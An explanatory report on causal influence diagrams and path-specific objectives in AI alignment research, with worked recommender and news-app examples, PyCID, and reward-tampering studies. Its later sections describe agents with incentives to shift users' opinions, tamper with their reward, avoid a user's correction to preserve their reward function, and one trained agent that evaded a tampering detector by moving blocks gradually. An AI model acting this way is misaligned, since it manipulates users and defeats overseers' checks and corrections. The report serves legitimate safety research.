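# Causal influence diagrams, path-specific objectives and agent discovery in practical AI alignment work

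## What are these methods, and what would count as using them?

A causal influence diagram is a graph of the situation in which an AI system acts. It shows what the system decides, what its training rewards and what lies in between, with arrows for cause and effect. AI safety researchers draw these graphs to work out, ideally before training the system, which parts of the world it could gain from influencing. Two other methods developed from these diagrams. Path-specific objectives change the training target so that it no longer rewards the system for influencing a chosen part of the world. Agent discovery starts with experiments on a system and infers a diagram from the results.

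*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses a content recommender as one of its two running examples. An algorithm picks posts for a user, and its designers reward it for clicks. They want it to pick posts that suit the user's interests. But it can also get clicks by showing polarising posts until the user's opinions have shifted and the user clicks more predictably, and the click count doesn't distinguish between these two methods.

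The obvious fix is a reward that penalizes changes of opinion for the worse, but someone would then have to specify which opinions are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call this task unenviable in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The three methods do not address which opinions are good.

A causal influence diagram would make the designers' worry precise. The recommender's diagram has an arrow from posts to opinions and another from opinions to clicks, so the recommender could get more clicks by changing someone's opinions. The designers fear that it has an instrumental control incentive over opinions. An agent has this incentive over a variable if its influence on that variable changes the utility it can obtain.

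A path-specific objective would change the recommender's training so that it gets credit only for the part of its effect on clicks that does not pass through opinions. Farquhar and his co-authors call such opinions delicate state, meaning a part of the environment that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. The recommender might still change opinions by accident, but training would not reward it for doing so.

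Agent discovery addresses doubts about whether the causal diagram is correct. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that modellers often assume their causal model without much justification, and a wrong diagram can lead to a wrong safety analysis. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This suggests testing the recommender by changing how users' opinions respond to posts, retraining the system, and checking whether it now picks different posts.

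### Structural causal models and interventions

All three methods rest on the structural causal model, a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes and chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the idea with a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected, and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. If the meat is on the grill, how much it cooks depends on the flame. Each equation has one effect on the left and its direct causes on the right, and drawing an arrow from each of these causes to its effect produces a graph.

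An intervention sets a variable from outside the model. If someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, the flame is low regardless of the knob's setting. In the model, this intervention replaces the equation for the flame with "flame = low" and leaves every other equation unchanged. If the knob was on high, the gas level remains high and the meat comes out rare. Effects follow the arrows forward, so the intervention can change the meat but not the knob or the gas. Setting a variable therefore differs from observing it, because someone can learn about the knob by seeing a low flame but not by making the flame low with kerosene.

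The standard notation for this is do(X = x), which means replacing the function for X with the constant x. A soft intervention gives X a new function instead, so X still responds to its causes but by a different rule. The proposed experiment on the recommender is a soft intervention because it changes how opinions respond to posts without setting anyone's opinion to a fixed value.

The grill example has no randomness, but the models that Everitt and his co-authors use do. All of it comes from exogenous variables, which lie outside the model. Each endogenous variable (one that the model explains) has its own exogenous variable, which represents whatever the modeller left out. Once the exogenous variables have their values, the equations determine everything else. A modeller can therefore ask what would have happened to the same user, with the same quirks, after a different post.

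### Decision, utility and chance nodes

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with each node labelled as a chance, utility or decision node. *Chance nodes*, which some of the papers call structure nodes, are variables with ordinary equations. *Utility nodes* hold numbers whose expected sum the agent tries to maximize. *Decision nodes* have no equation until the agent supplies one through its policy, the rule by which it chooses. Once a policy is in place, the diagram becomes a structural causal model again and the usual interventions apply.

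By convention, decisions are squares or rectangles and chance nodes are round. The first paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), draws utilities as yellow octagons, while later papers mostly use diamonds. An arrow into a decision is an information link. It is usually dotted and shows what the agent knows when it chooses. The 2019 paper gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The best answer depends on how active the person is, which the system cannot observe, so the dotted arrow comes from the step count on a fitness tracker.

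The recommender diagram needs only three nodes: a square for the posts the system shows, a circle for the user's opinion, and a diamond for clicks. One arrow runs from posts to opinion and another from opinion to clicks. A third runs directly from posts to clicks, because people also click on things that simply interest them. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) uses the same structure for a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, a choice that affects students' test results both directly and indirectly.

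An example with invented numbers shows what the equations add to the diagram. Suppose that all users start with mild opinions and that the system can show either a political post or an apolitical one. Political posts harden the opinions of 40% of users, and apolitical posts harden nobody's. Users with hardened opinions click on 90 of every 100 political posts, and users with mild opinions click on 30. Both groups click on 50 of every 100 apolitical posts.

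| | Political post | Apolitical post |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 100 posts, opinions free to change | 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 = 54 | 50 |
| Clicks per 100 posts, under do(opinion = mild) | 30 | 50 |

A recommender that maximises clicks will show politics, which scores 54 against 50 for the alternative. If an intervention holds users' opinions fixed, politics scores far lower than the alternative, so its whole advantage came from changing those opinions.

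The question can also be put as a nested counterfactual, which is one hypothetical inside another. How many clicks would a political post get if users' opinions were what they would have been after an *apolitical* post? The model first computes the opinion that would have followed the apolitical post, then puts that opinion into the equation for clicks on the political post. The answer is again 30. The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive uses this construction, and so do path-specific objectives. A recommender trained on a path-specific objective, with the apolitical post as its baseline, would score the political post at 30 and not show it.

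The diagram itself contains none of these numbers. According to *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, it specifies the agent's decisions, its objectives, the causal relationships in the environment and the limits on the agent's information. A designer can sketch all of this before there is any data, but the sketch can't show whether the route through opinion is worth 24 clicks or a hundredth of one. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that purely graphical results cannot compare the strength of incentives.

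The same paper acknowledges that the modeller must already know the causal relationships, but says these often follow from the designers' choices about the agent and its objective. That is true of about half of the recommender diagram. The designers know that clicks are the reward because they chose that reward, but the arrow from posts to opinion is a claim about people, which design documents can't establish.

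Causal influence diagrams are sometimes loosely called "causal incentive diagrams". The papers use the term "influence", but most of them come from a research group called the Causal Incentives Working Group.

### Where the diagrams came from

Influence diagrams are much older than their use in AI safety. *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* dates their first use to 1973, when analysts modelled political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to value information collected by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. A conventional decision tree could not hold all the scenarios. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor…*, credits Ronald Howard and James Matheson with introducing the diagrams in the late 1970s, and notes that their original manuscript, a 1981 technical report, first appeared in the archival literature when his journal printed it in 2005. These diagrams helped people make better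 decisions, and their arrows did not have to represent causation. Causal modelling developed separately, from the work of the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s to that of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who fully developed structural causal models and formalised the do-notation. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed a hybrid of influence diagrams and causal models in 2002.

The AI safety programme began in 2019, when Everitt, Ortega and two colleagues at DeepMind published the first paper. Ryan Carey, then at Oxford, recalls in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024) that he talked with Tom Everitt that year at the Future of Humanity Institute about whether Pearl's models might bear on AI safety. They and their co-authors changed the diagrams' purpose from advising a decision-maker to predicting what a machine learning system will do once training has optimised it for an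 objective, which *Agent Incentives* describes as inverting the perspective. PyCID, a Python library for the calculations, was available by 2021. By 2023 the working group had members at Google DeepMind, Oxford, Imperial College London and several other universities, according to Carey, Fox and Everitt's slides, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (2023). Most of the early output was mathematics. Carey describes the approach of his own thesis as conceptual and theoretical, and says it includes no AI experiments.

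### Four degrees of use

People can easily mean different things when they say that somebody "uses" these methods. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, a blog post for a general audience, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) write that the diagrams help to show risks before training and can inspire better agent designs. These are separate claims, and both could be true even if nobody had trained anything. This report therefore places every case in the later sections on a scale with four degrees of use, each of which can be illustrated with a hypothetical example involving the recommender.

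*Explanatory use* means drawing a diagram to explain or compare proposals. A researcher might draw the three nodes in a paper to show why training on clicks might shift opinions, or draw two published training schemes side by side to show where they differ. These diagrams don't change the systems they describe, so the use is explanatory even if the recommender has a billion users.

In *design use*, an analysis shapes a method. For example, a team planning a recommender notices a path through the user's opinions in its diagram, and therefore decides to reward predicted clicks from a separately trained model of the user's original tastes (a remedy that *Agent Incentives* suggests). If the team had picked predicted clicks because they were cheaper to collect, and somebody drew the diagram a year later to explain why the choice was a good one, that would be explanatory use. The finished system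 would be identical in both cases, so a claim of design use needs some evidence about how the method came about.

*Experimental use* means that researchers run a method or a measure on a trained system. They might train one recommender on clicks and another on a path-specific objective, give both the same simulated users, and compare how far the users' opinions drift. Working out the optimal policy by hand, as in the table above, would not qualify, because no system is trained. The category includes both small agents in a grid of a few squares and large language models, and a result from the grid may be very weak evidence about a language model.

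*Deployed use* means applying a method to a system in service. For example, a company might train the recommender its customers use on a path-specific objective, or its safety team might run an agent discovery test on each new version before release. Employing the people who invented the method is not enough, nor is the code being free to download.

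## How does a diagram show what an agent has an incentive to influence?

A designer might use the recommender's diagram to ask whether the system would do better if it knew a user's opinions, whether it would do better if it could set them, and whether its choice of posts gives it a way to set them. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define each of these ideas exactly and give a test for each that needs only the arrows. Under the test for influence, an agent can have an instrumental control incentive over a variable only if some route along the arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to its utility. How much the agent can gain through such a route depends on numbers, so it helps to start with a numerical example.

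### One article and two days of clicks

Suppose a news app picks one article for a user with moderate opinions, and its designers reward it for clicks today and tomorrow. In this made-up example, the user clicks on a neutral article with probability 0.6 and on an extreme one with probability 0.5. The neutral article makes the user's opinions extreme with probability 0.1, and the extreme article does so with probability 0.8. Tomorrow the app shows everyone the same page, which a moderate user clicks on with probability 0.5 and an extreme user with probability 0.9.

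In the diagram, arrows run from the article to today's click, from the article to the user's opinion, and from the user's opinion to tomorrow's click. Both clicks are utility nodes, and the app maximises their expected sum.

| Article | Opinion tomorrow | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | As the neutral article leaves it | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 1.14 |
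| Extreme | As the extreme article leaves it | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 | 1.32 |
| Extreme | As the neutral article would have left it | 0.5 | 0.54 | 1.04 |

The extreme article gets 0.1 fewer clicks than the neutral one today but leads to 0.28 more tomorrow, so an app that maximises clicks will show it. The bottom row is a nested counterfactual, in which the user gets the extreme article but ends up with the opinions that the neutral one would have produced. The app chooses the extreme article only because of its effect on the user's opinions, since without that effect the article's score falls from 1.32 to 1.04, below the neutral article's 1.14.

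The formal definition makes the same comparison. Write D for the decision, X for the variable in question and U for total utility. X_d is the value X would have taken if the agent had chosen d. U with the subscript X_d is the utility the agent would get if it followed its policy as usual but X took that other value. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation it might face and some alternative decision d for which

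E[U_{X_d} | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes].

In the example, d is the neutral article, and the two sides are 1.04 and 1.32. Statisticians call the difference between them a natural indirect effect, which is the part of a cause's effect that passes through a particular intermediate variable.

The definition of an instrumental control incentive covers harm only if that harm helps the agent achieve its objective, so it leaves out side effects. If the extreme article also ruins the user's sleep, but sleep doesn't affect clicks, the app has no instrumental control incentive over sleep, however reliably it causes insomnia.

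The definition also covers some cases in which the agent does no harm, because the formula requires only that the two sides differ, not that the agent's actual choice exploits the difference. Suppose the neutral article were much more popular and got a click today with probability 0.9. Its total would rise to 1.44, and the app would show it. But if the user's opinion could still end up where the extreme article would have left it, the app would get 0.9 + 0.82 = 1.72. The two sides still differ, so the app has an instrumental control incentive over opinion, even though its best available policy is to leave opinions mostly alone. Having the incentive therefore does not mean that the app will act on it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier notion of intention, from Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues in 2015, is more refined in this respect because it picks out only the variables that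 determine what an optimal policy does. They add that the earlier definition was not properly formal and might not apply to every diagram.

### The other three incentives

The instrumental control incentive is one of four related concepts. Decision analysts have used value of information since the 1960s and value of control since the 1980s. AI safety researchers later introduced response incentives and instrumental control incentives together.

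| Concept | Question about a variable X | Test on a graph with one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the agent get more utility if it observed X before deciding? | Add an arrow from X to the decision; X is then a requisite observation |
| Response incentive | Would every optimal policy decide differently after some change to X? | A directed path from X to the decision in the minimal reduction |
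| Value of control | Would the agent get more utility if it could choose the rule that governs X? | A directed path from X to a utility in the minimal reduction |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does the decision's effect on X alter the utility? | A directed path from the decision to a utility through X |

A *requisite* observation can give the agent information about its utility beyond what its decision and other observations provide. The *minimal reduction* is the graph with the arrows from nonrequisite observations into the decision removed. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a plain-language account by the same research group, gives the example of a sprinkler that can respond to the newspaper's arrival. The arrow from the newspaper to the sprinkler is nonrequisite, so deleting it doesn't lower the expected utility the agent can achieve.

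Value of control is the easiest of these to compute for the news app. If the app could set opinion directly, it would make every user extreme and get 0.9 clicks tomorrow. It would no longer have to show the extreme article to shift opinion, so it would show the neutral one and get 0.6 clicks today. The total is 1.5 clicks, compared with the 1.32 it can actually get, so the value of controlling opinion is 0.18 clicks.

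The 2019 paper that began the programme defined an incentive to influence something as value of control, and called it an "intervention incentive". *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that this definition overstates the incentives that shape behaviour. For example, a chess program always has value of control over its opponent's immediate resignation, because it would win at once, but it has no way to bring the resignation about. The 2020 paper's replacement definition also requires that the decision can affect the variable, which is the first half of the path on the graph. In the full recommender diagram of *Agent Incentives*, the user's *original* opinions have value of control but no instrumental control incentive, because no choice of posts can change what someone thought beforehand.

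Information has value to the app only if the app might not already have it. Suppose that half of the users already hold extreme opinions and will keep them whatever they read, and that today's click probabilities are the same for everybody. The users who are already extreme average 1.5 clicks with the neutral article and 1.4 with the extreme one. If the app can't tell users apart, it shows everyone the extreme article, because that averages 1.36 clicks across all users and the neutral article averages 1.32. If it can, it shows the neutral article to people who are already extreme and the extreme article to moderates, which raises the average to 1.41. The information is therefore worth 0.05 clicks per user, and the app uses it to target extreme articles at the people whose opinions it can still change. The app also has a response incentive on the user's starting opinion, because every optimal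 policy treats moderates differently from people who are already extreme.

### Reading requisite observations off the graph

Directed paths are easy to see. Requisiteness takes more work, because information can also travel against the arrows. The test uses *d-separation*, a set of rules for deciding when some variables block the flow of information between others. In a chain, knowing the middle variable blocks the flow from one end to the other. Knowing a common cause likewise blocks the flow between its effects. A common effect behaves the opposite way: its causes are unconnected until somebody observes it, or something downstream of it. (Rain and a sprinkler may have nothing to do with each other, but someone who finds the lawn wet and knows it hasn't rained can conclude that the sprinkler ran.)

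Everitt and colleagues apply this to a university that trains a model to predict applicants' grades. The model's inputs are each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is its accuracy. They assume that race affects which school a student attends, school affects the quality of their education, education affects grades, and gender affects none of these. School is then a requisite observation and gender is not, so the minimal reduction keeps the arrow from school to the prediction and drops the one from gender.

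A path still runs from race to school to the prediction. The model therefore has a response incentive on race, even though race is not one of its inputs and adding it would not improve the predictions once school is included. Under a standard definition of fairness, a decision is counterfactually unfair if it would have been different had the person's race or gender been different. The paper proves that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to a sensitive attribute exactly when there is a response incentive on that attribute.

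The suggested fix is to hide the school from the model, which leaves race with no path to the prediction. But race now has positive value of information, so a model that had access to it, or to an unexpected correlate, would use it. *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes how to formally understand such proxies as an important open question.

A response incentive can also be something a designer wants. A system that should shut down on command needs one on its shutdown button.

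### What a path proves and what a missing path proves

All four tests are sound and complete. Soundness means that if a graph fails the test, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive. The proof for instrumental control is short. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent decides. If no path leads from X to a utility, then changing X doesn't change the utility. In both cases, the two sides of the definition are equal.

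Completeness means that if the graph passes the test, *some* set of equations with those arrows produces the incentive. The proof works by constructing such equations. A designer's own system may have different equations that produce no incentive. Suppose that in the news example both articles turned users extreme with probability 0.1. A modeller could draw the same three arrows, but the choice of article would no longer affect opinion, so there would be no incentive to influence it. The papers use the word "admits" for this reason, as in a graph "admits" an incentive. Completeness also means that no better test can be devised from the graph alone, because any test that ruled out the incentive in more graphs would rule it out in some that can produce it.

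A proof for value of information must show that an observation can change which decision is best. Showing that the observation and the utility can be statistically dependent is not enough, since the observation might change only the spread of the utility. Everitt and his co-authors write that a 1999 attempt by Nielsen and Jensen had this gap, and they claim to give the first correct proof.

A designer therefore learns more from a missing path than from one that is present. The recommender's designers can use this by rewarding clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes, instead of actual clicks. The posts can still change the user's opinions, but no arrow runs from the changed opinions to the reward, so the soundness proof rules out an instrumental control incentive over them, whatever numbers are used. In the news example, a reward that always credited tomorrow's click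 at the moderate user's rate of 0.5 would give the neutral article 1.1 and the extreme one 1.0.

This works only if the predictions are about the original user. If the designers train the click model on logs from people who have already read a week of extreme articles, the effect of those articles gets into the predictions, and so into the reward. Everitt and his co-authors suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own. Whether the arrow is absent therefore depends on how the training data was collected, which is easy to overlook in a diagram with five nodes.

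Paths are much less informative when there are many of them. In a system whose outputs affect nearly everything that later affects its reward, almost every variable will pass the test for an instrumental control incentive, and a designer would have to estimate how large the effects are to tell which variables matter.

### Three assumptions

The definitions concern optimal policies. Carey and colleagues describe incentive analysis as an imperfect way to predict behaviour, which assumes that an agent is "smart enough" to do what serves its goals. Training can leave a system well short of the optimal policy. For example, a news app that has never learned how extreme articles affect tomorrow's clicks has the incentive but doesn't act on it.

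The modeller must also have the right graph. If the app's designers leave out the arrow from article to opinion, the test will find no incentive to influence opinion, even if the articles do change people's opinions. Everitt and colleagues add that causal diagrams cannot easily express causal relationships that change over time. Some situations also allow more than one reasonable graph.

The basic tests cover only problems with a single decision, but these include supervised learning, and also reinforcement learning (training by reward over many steps) if the modeller treats the choice of a whole policy as one decision. The modeller can also fix the agent's later decisions in advance, as the news example did by having the app show everyone the same page tomorrow. The answer then depends on what the modeller fixed. If moderates and extremists clicked on tomorrow's page equally often, the incentive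 to influence opinion would disappear. The Causal Incentives Working Group lists a later paper that extends the value-of-information test to certain diagrams with several decisions.

### Drawing the safety proposals side by side

One of the first uses of the diagrams was to compare proposals for safe artificial general intelligence (AI that can exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks). The proposals came from different groups with different vocabularies, so it was hard to tell where they disagreed. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) redrew the main proposals as diagrams.

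Reward modelling and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning are both ways for an agent to learn what a person wants, but their diagrams connect human preferences to the reward differently. In reward modelling, people give feedback on the agent's behaviour, and a model trained on that feedback supplies the reward, so the diagram shows preferences affecting the reward only through the feedback data. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the agent act in the same environment and pursue the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, and the agent has to infer it from what the person does. The diagram for this scheme has an arrow directly from human preferences to the reward.

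Under the path test, the reward-modelling diagram allows an incentive to influence the feedback, because the agent's actions affect the feedback and the feedback affects later rewards. In the diagram of the cooperative scheme, the reward depends on the person's actual preferences, which the agent's actions do not affect.

The paper's clearest example is a question-answering system that predicts share prices and is rewarded for accuracy. If it predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, and enough people trust it, the company may go bankrupt, making the prediction true. On the diagram, a path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. Ordinary supervised learning has no such path in training, because the correct labels don't depend on the system's answers. A *counterfactual oracle*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017, removes the path by basing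 the reward on how accurate the answer would have been if nobody had read it. Its diagram contains two copies of the world, and only the copy where nobody reads the answer has an arrow to the reward.

The diagram gives a less clear result for debate. Two systems argue for different answers, a person judges, and the winner gets the reward. Each system's statements affect the judgement, which determines its reward, so each has an incentive to influence the judge, as the setup intends. But the graph has the same arrows whether a system wins with a good argument or with a trick. The paper acknowledges that nothing guarantees the winning answer is correct.

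Causal influence diagrams have other limits. The same situation can produce different diagrams, depending on whether the modeller merges several variables into one node or splits one node into several. Comprehensive AI services, a proposal for large collections of narrow systems, doesn't fit them well because the collection as a whole doesn't naturally look like an agent.

When the authors presented the paper on an online forum and asked whether the diagrams were helpful, several commenters liked them. One objected that the counterfactual oracle hadn't fixed the incentive, because the proposal relied on an automated scoring system that nobody had shown to be safe from manipulation. An author agreed that the argument held only under such assumptions. The same commenter questioned the claim that a deployed agent acts as if it were still optimising its training reward, and the author agreed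 to weaken that claim.

Another commenter doubted the whole approach, arguing that each box stands for a complicated function and that what is inside the boxes usually matters much more than how they connect. The commenter added that different authors might divide a system into boxes differently, which would make their diagrams hard to compare. The author replied that the proposals themselves were already hard to compare, since some were loose sketches and others were fairly detailed training procedures, and that people notice this when they try to draw them. The author did not claim that these were the only diagrams worth using, but pointed out that they have an exact mathematical meaning, which ordinary information-flow charts seem to lack. The commenter accepted these points but still suggested that the paper was using the diagrams in a "communicative / metaphorical" way.

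The comparison contains no equations for any particular system and estimates no incentives. It was meant as an accessible introduction to the field. Every proposal it covers existed before anyone drew its diagram, so its use of diagrams seems explanatory.

Researchers still use causal influence diagrams to state problems precisely. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. Here too, the diagrams serve mainly to explain.

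### PyCID

A diagram with sixty nodes is hard to check by eye. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a free Python library that checks diagrams automatically. The user lists the arrows and names the decisions and utilities, and the library runs the four graphical tests. For the recommender, it returns the posts, the influenced opinions and the clicks as the nodes that admit an instrumental control incentive. When the user replaces actual clicks with predicted clicks, the library no longer returns the influenced opinions.

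If the user also supplies probabilities, PyCID can calculate the optimal policy, its expected utility, the effects of interventions and the value of information. It could reproduce the 1.14 and 1.32 from the news example in a few lines of code. The 1.04 is harder to reproduce because it involves nested counterfactuals, which need a full structural causal model. In 2021 the developers listed support for nested counterfactuals as a likely extension, which would also let PyCID measure instrumental control incentives.

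The library also handles several agents. In one of the paper's examples, two self-driving taxis choose in turn whether to wait at an expensive hotel or a cheap one. PyCID finds three Nash equilibria (combinations of strategies in which neither taxi gains by switching alone) and discards the two that rest on threats a rational taxi would never carry out. Another function generates random diagrams, which is useful for finding counterexamples to conjectures.

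PyCID calculates what an ideal agent would do in a model that somebody has typed in, so none of this involves a trained system. The calculation is the same as in the table of clicks, but faster. PyCID can support explanatory use, and it could support design use if a team changed a system because of its results. The *PyCID* paper offers only textbook-sized examples. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which calls PyCID "our open source Python library", uses it to build two more examples, a job market and a pair of warehouse robots, and recommends it as a testbed for future research.

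Development appears to have stopped soon afterwards. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the code last changed on 19 September 2023, and by August 2025 it had 109 stars (bookmarks by other programmers) and 17 copies made for further development. The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* download page offers version 0.8.2, which still analyses incentives only in diagrams with a single decision.

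## Did the analysis change how reinforcement learning agents were trained?

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at DeepMind and their collaborators studied a harder version of the recommender's problem, in which the agent can interfere with its reward signal or with a supervisor who overrides its actions. They presented training rules that remove the incentive to interfere, and some of these rules worked on trained agents in simulation. But most of the rules came from earlier work, and the researchers used the diagrams to explain them afterwards.

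### Reward tampering

Textbook reinforcement learning treats the reward as a number that comes from outside the agent. In practice, a program calculates it from sensor data, and people update the program. An agent that can affect the data, the program or the people may get more reward by tampering than by doing its task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analysed this problem with causal influence diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

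The running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also step on tiles that change what the program rewards. The best policy for an ordinary agent is to make the program reward both rocks and diamonds, then push them all into the goal area.

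In the diagram, the path the designers want runs from the agent's action through the positions of the rocks and diamonds to the reward. Another path runs from the action through the next version of the reward function to the reward.

*Current-reward-function optimisation* removes the second path. The agent predicts what will happen under different plans and scores every future state with the reward function it has now. If S_t is the state at step t and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that step, an agent planning at step k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future steps, whereas an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t). The agent's action comes after Θ_k, so it can't affect Θ_k. No arrow runs from later reward functions to the rewards the agent is maximising, so it gains nothing directly by rewriting those functions.

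However, a longer path remains. The agent's future reward function will guide its future actions, which affect the states that its current function scores. An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to preserve its reward function, so in the grid it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. A second variant removes this path too by having the agent plan as if it would follow its current reward function for the rest of the episode, even though it won't. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds.

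*Counterfactual rewards* use the same method as the counterfactual oracle. The agent scores states with the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent's actual actions cannot change that hypothetical reward function, so no path leads from its action through the reward function to the reward, except through what the agent learns and does later. The agent may still have an incentive to learn more about what the user would have chosen, and Everitt and his co-authors warn that it could seek this information by forcefully interrogating someone. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the hypothetical case.

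These conclusions depend on the absence of certain arrows from the diagrams. For example, the diagrams assume that nothing else in the world reacts directly to the agent's reward function. If other parties can inspect the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues write that their assumptions would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling, and making them visible seems to be the diagrams' main contribution here.

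The paper uses causal analysis to explain methods that already existed. It traces current-reward-function optimisation to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code, and counterfactual rewards to Stuart Armstrong and others. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues say that the solutions "were initially developed independently of formal causal analysis". The paper also deduces how optimal agents would behave in the grid, and leaves practical algorithms and empirical tests as an important next step.

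### Decoupled approval

Three of the paper's four authors then helped build a method that does run on trained agents. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) first replaces rewards with approval. A supervisor scores how good an action would be in the current state, including its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to pick the action with the highest expected approval, without planning ahead. But an action that corrupts the supervisor's score can still receive a high score as a result.

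Decoupling addresses this by having the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent carries out the first and requests the supervisor's feedback on the second. If the first action tampers with the feedback, the distorted score makes the second action more or less likely, rather than the first.

The paper's smallest example has one good action, with a true approval of 1, and one tampering action, with a true approval of 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. The last row of this table assumes the agent currently tampers half the time.

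| | Good action | Tampering action |
|---|---|---|
| True approval | 1 | 0 |
| Score when the agent asks about the action it takes | 1 | 10 |
| Average score under decoupling | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Without decoupling, the agent learns to tamper, but decoupling makes tampering raise the average score of both questions equally. The good action therefore stays ahead by 1 no matter how often the agent tampers.

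One version of the algorithm uses policy gradients, a standard method that adjusts the policy's parameters in proportion to the score. If k is the action the agent asks about, δ its true approval and c the amount added by tampering, the average adjustment is proportional to

E[(δ + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)].

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to one, so the average adjustment is the same as it would have been without tampering. Separating c from the gradient is valid only because the agent draws the two actions independently and c is the same whichever action the agent asks about.

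Uesato and colleagues think this second condition is too strong for many real settings. An action might raise the score only for questions about itself, as a sales pitch might persuade a customer to approve of that pitch and nothing else. They suspect that decoupling could still help if such actions were rare enough, but leave the proof to future work.

A second version of the algorithm, based on Q-learning (which keeps a running estimate of each action's value), revealed a subtler problem. During training, the policy sometimes favours tampering, and when it does, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more. Questions about tampering therefore tend to coincide with inflated scores, although asking them doesn't inflate the scores. The policy is a confounder, meaning a common cause of the questions and the inflated scores.

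The correction is to make larger updates for questions the agent seldom asks. Uesato and his co-authors ran each algorithm 100 times on the two-action example, from random starting estimates. The estimates favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs with the correction, in 15 runs without it, and in no runs when the agent asked about the action it took.

This example shows a limit of the path test for instrumental control incentives. No causal path runs from the question to the corruption, but the uncorrected algorithm often learns to tamper. Both versions of the algorithm use the same feedback function, so a diagram based on that function alone would not distinguish them.

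### The apple-gathering experiments

To test the method on neural networks, the researchers needed an environment in which tampering was possible. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which the reward reaches the agent through physical objects. The position of one block relative to another represents a number, and the agent receives whatever number the blocks currently represent. The agent can therefore change its own feedback by pushing or carrying a block. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

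In the main task, the agent gathers small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10 points. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the number shown by the blocks ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

The reference agent received the true reward through a secure channel. The approval scores came from that agent's network, which had learned the task well but did not penalise tampering.

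| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Reference agent with secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, uncorrected | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
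| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

The reference agent gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is a rough measure of accidental tampering. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. The tampering detector missed no episode with tampering on a separate agent. But the agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes.

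Much of the improvement came from approval rather than decoupling. Among the Q-learning agents, switching from rewards to approval cut tampering from 78% to 26%, and adding decoupling with the correction cut it to 12%. An agent that doesn't plan ahead won't cross a room to reach the blocks, so the approval agent without decoupling tampered only when its route to the apples passed close to the blocks. Uesato and his co-authors warn that this depends on the task, and that approval alone may do much worse where opportunities to tamper lie along the best route.

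The approval signal was also unusually good. It came from a network trained on the true reward, which scored every step of training, roughly 100 million steps for most agents. No human supervisor could answer that many questions. People may also find decoupled questions harder, because they must judge actions whose results they never see. Each figure averages only two training runs, although the tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs for every agent except the ordinary ones.

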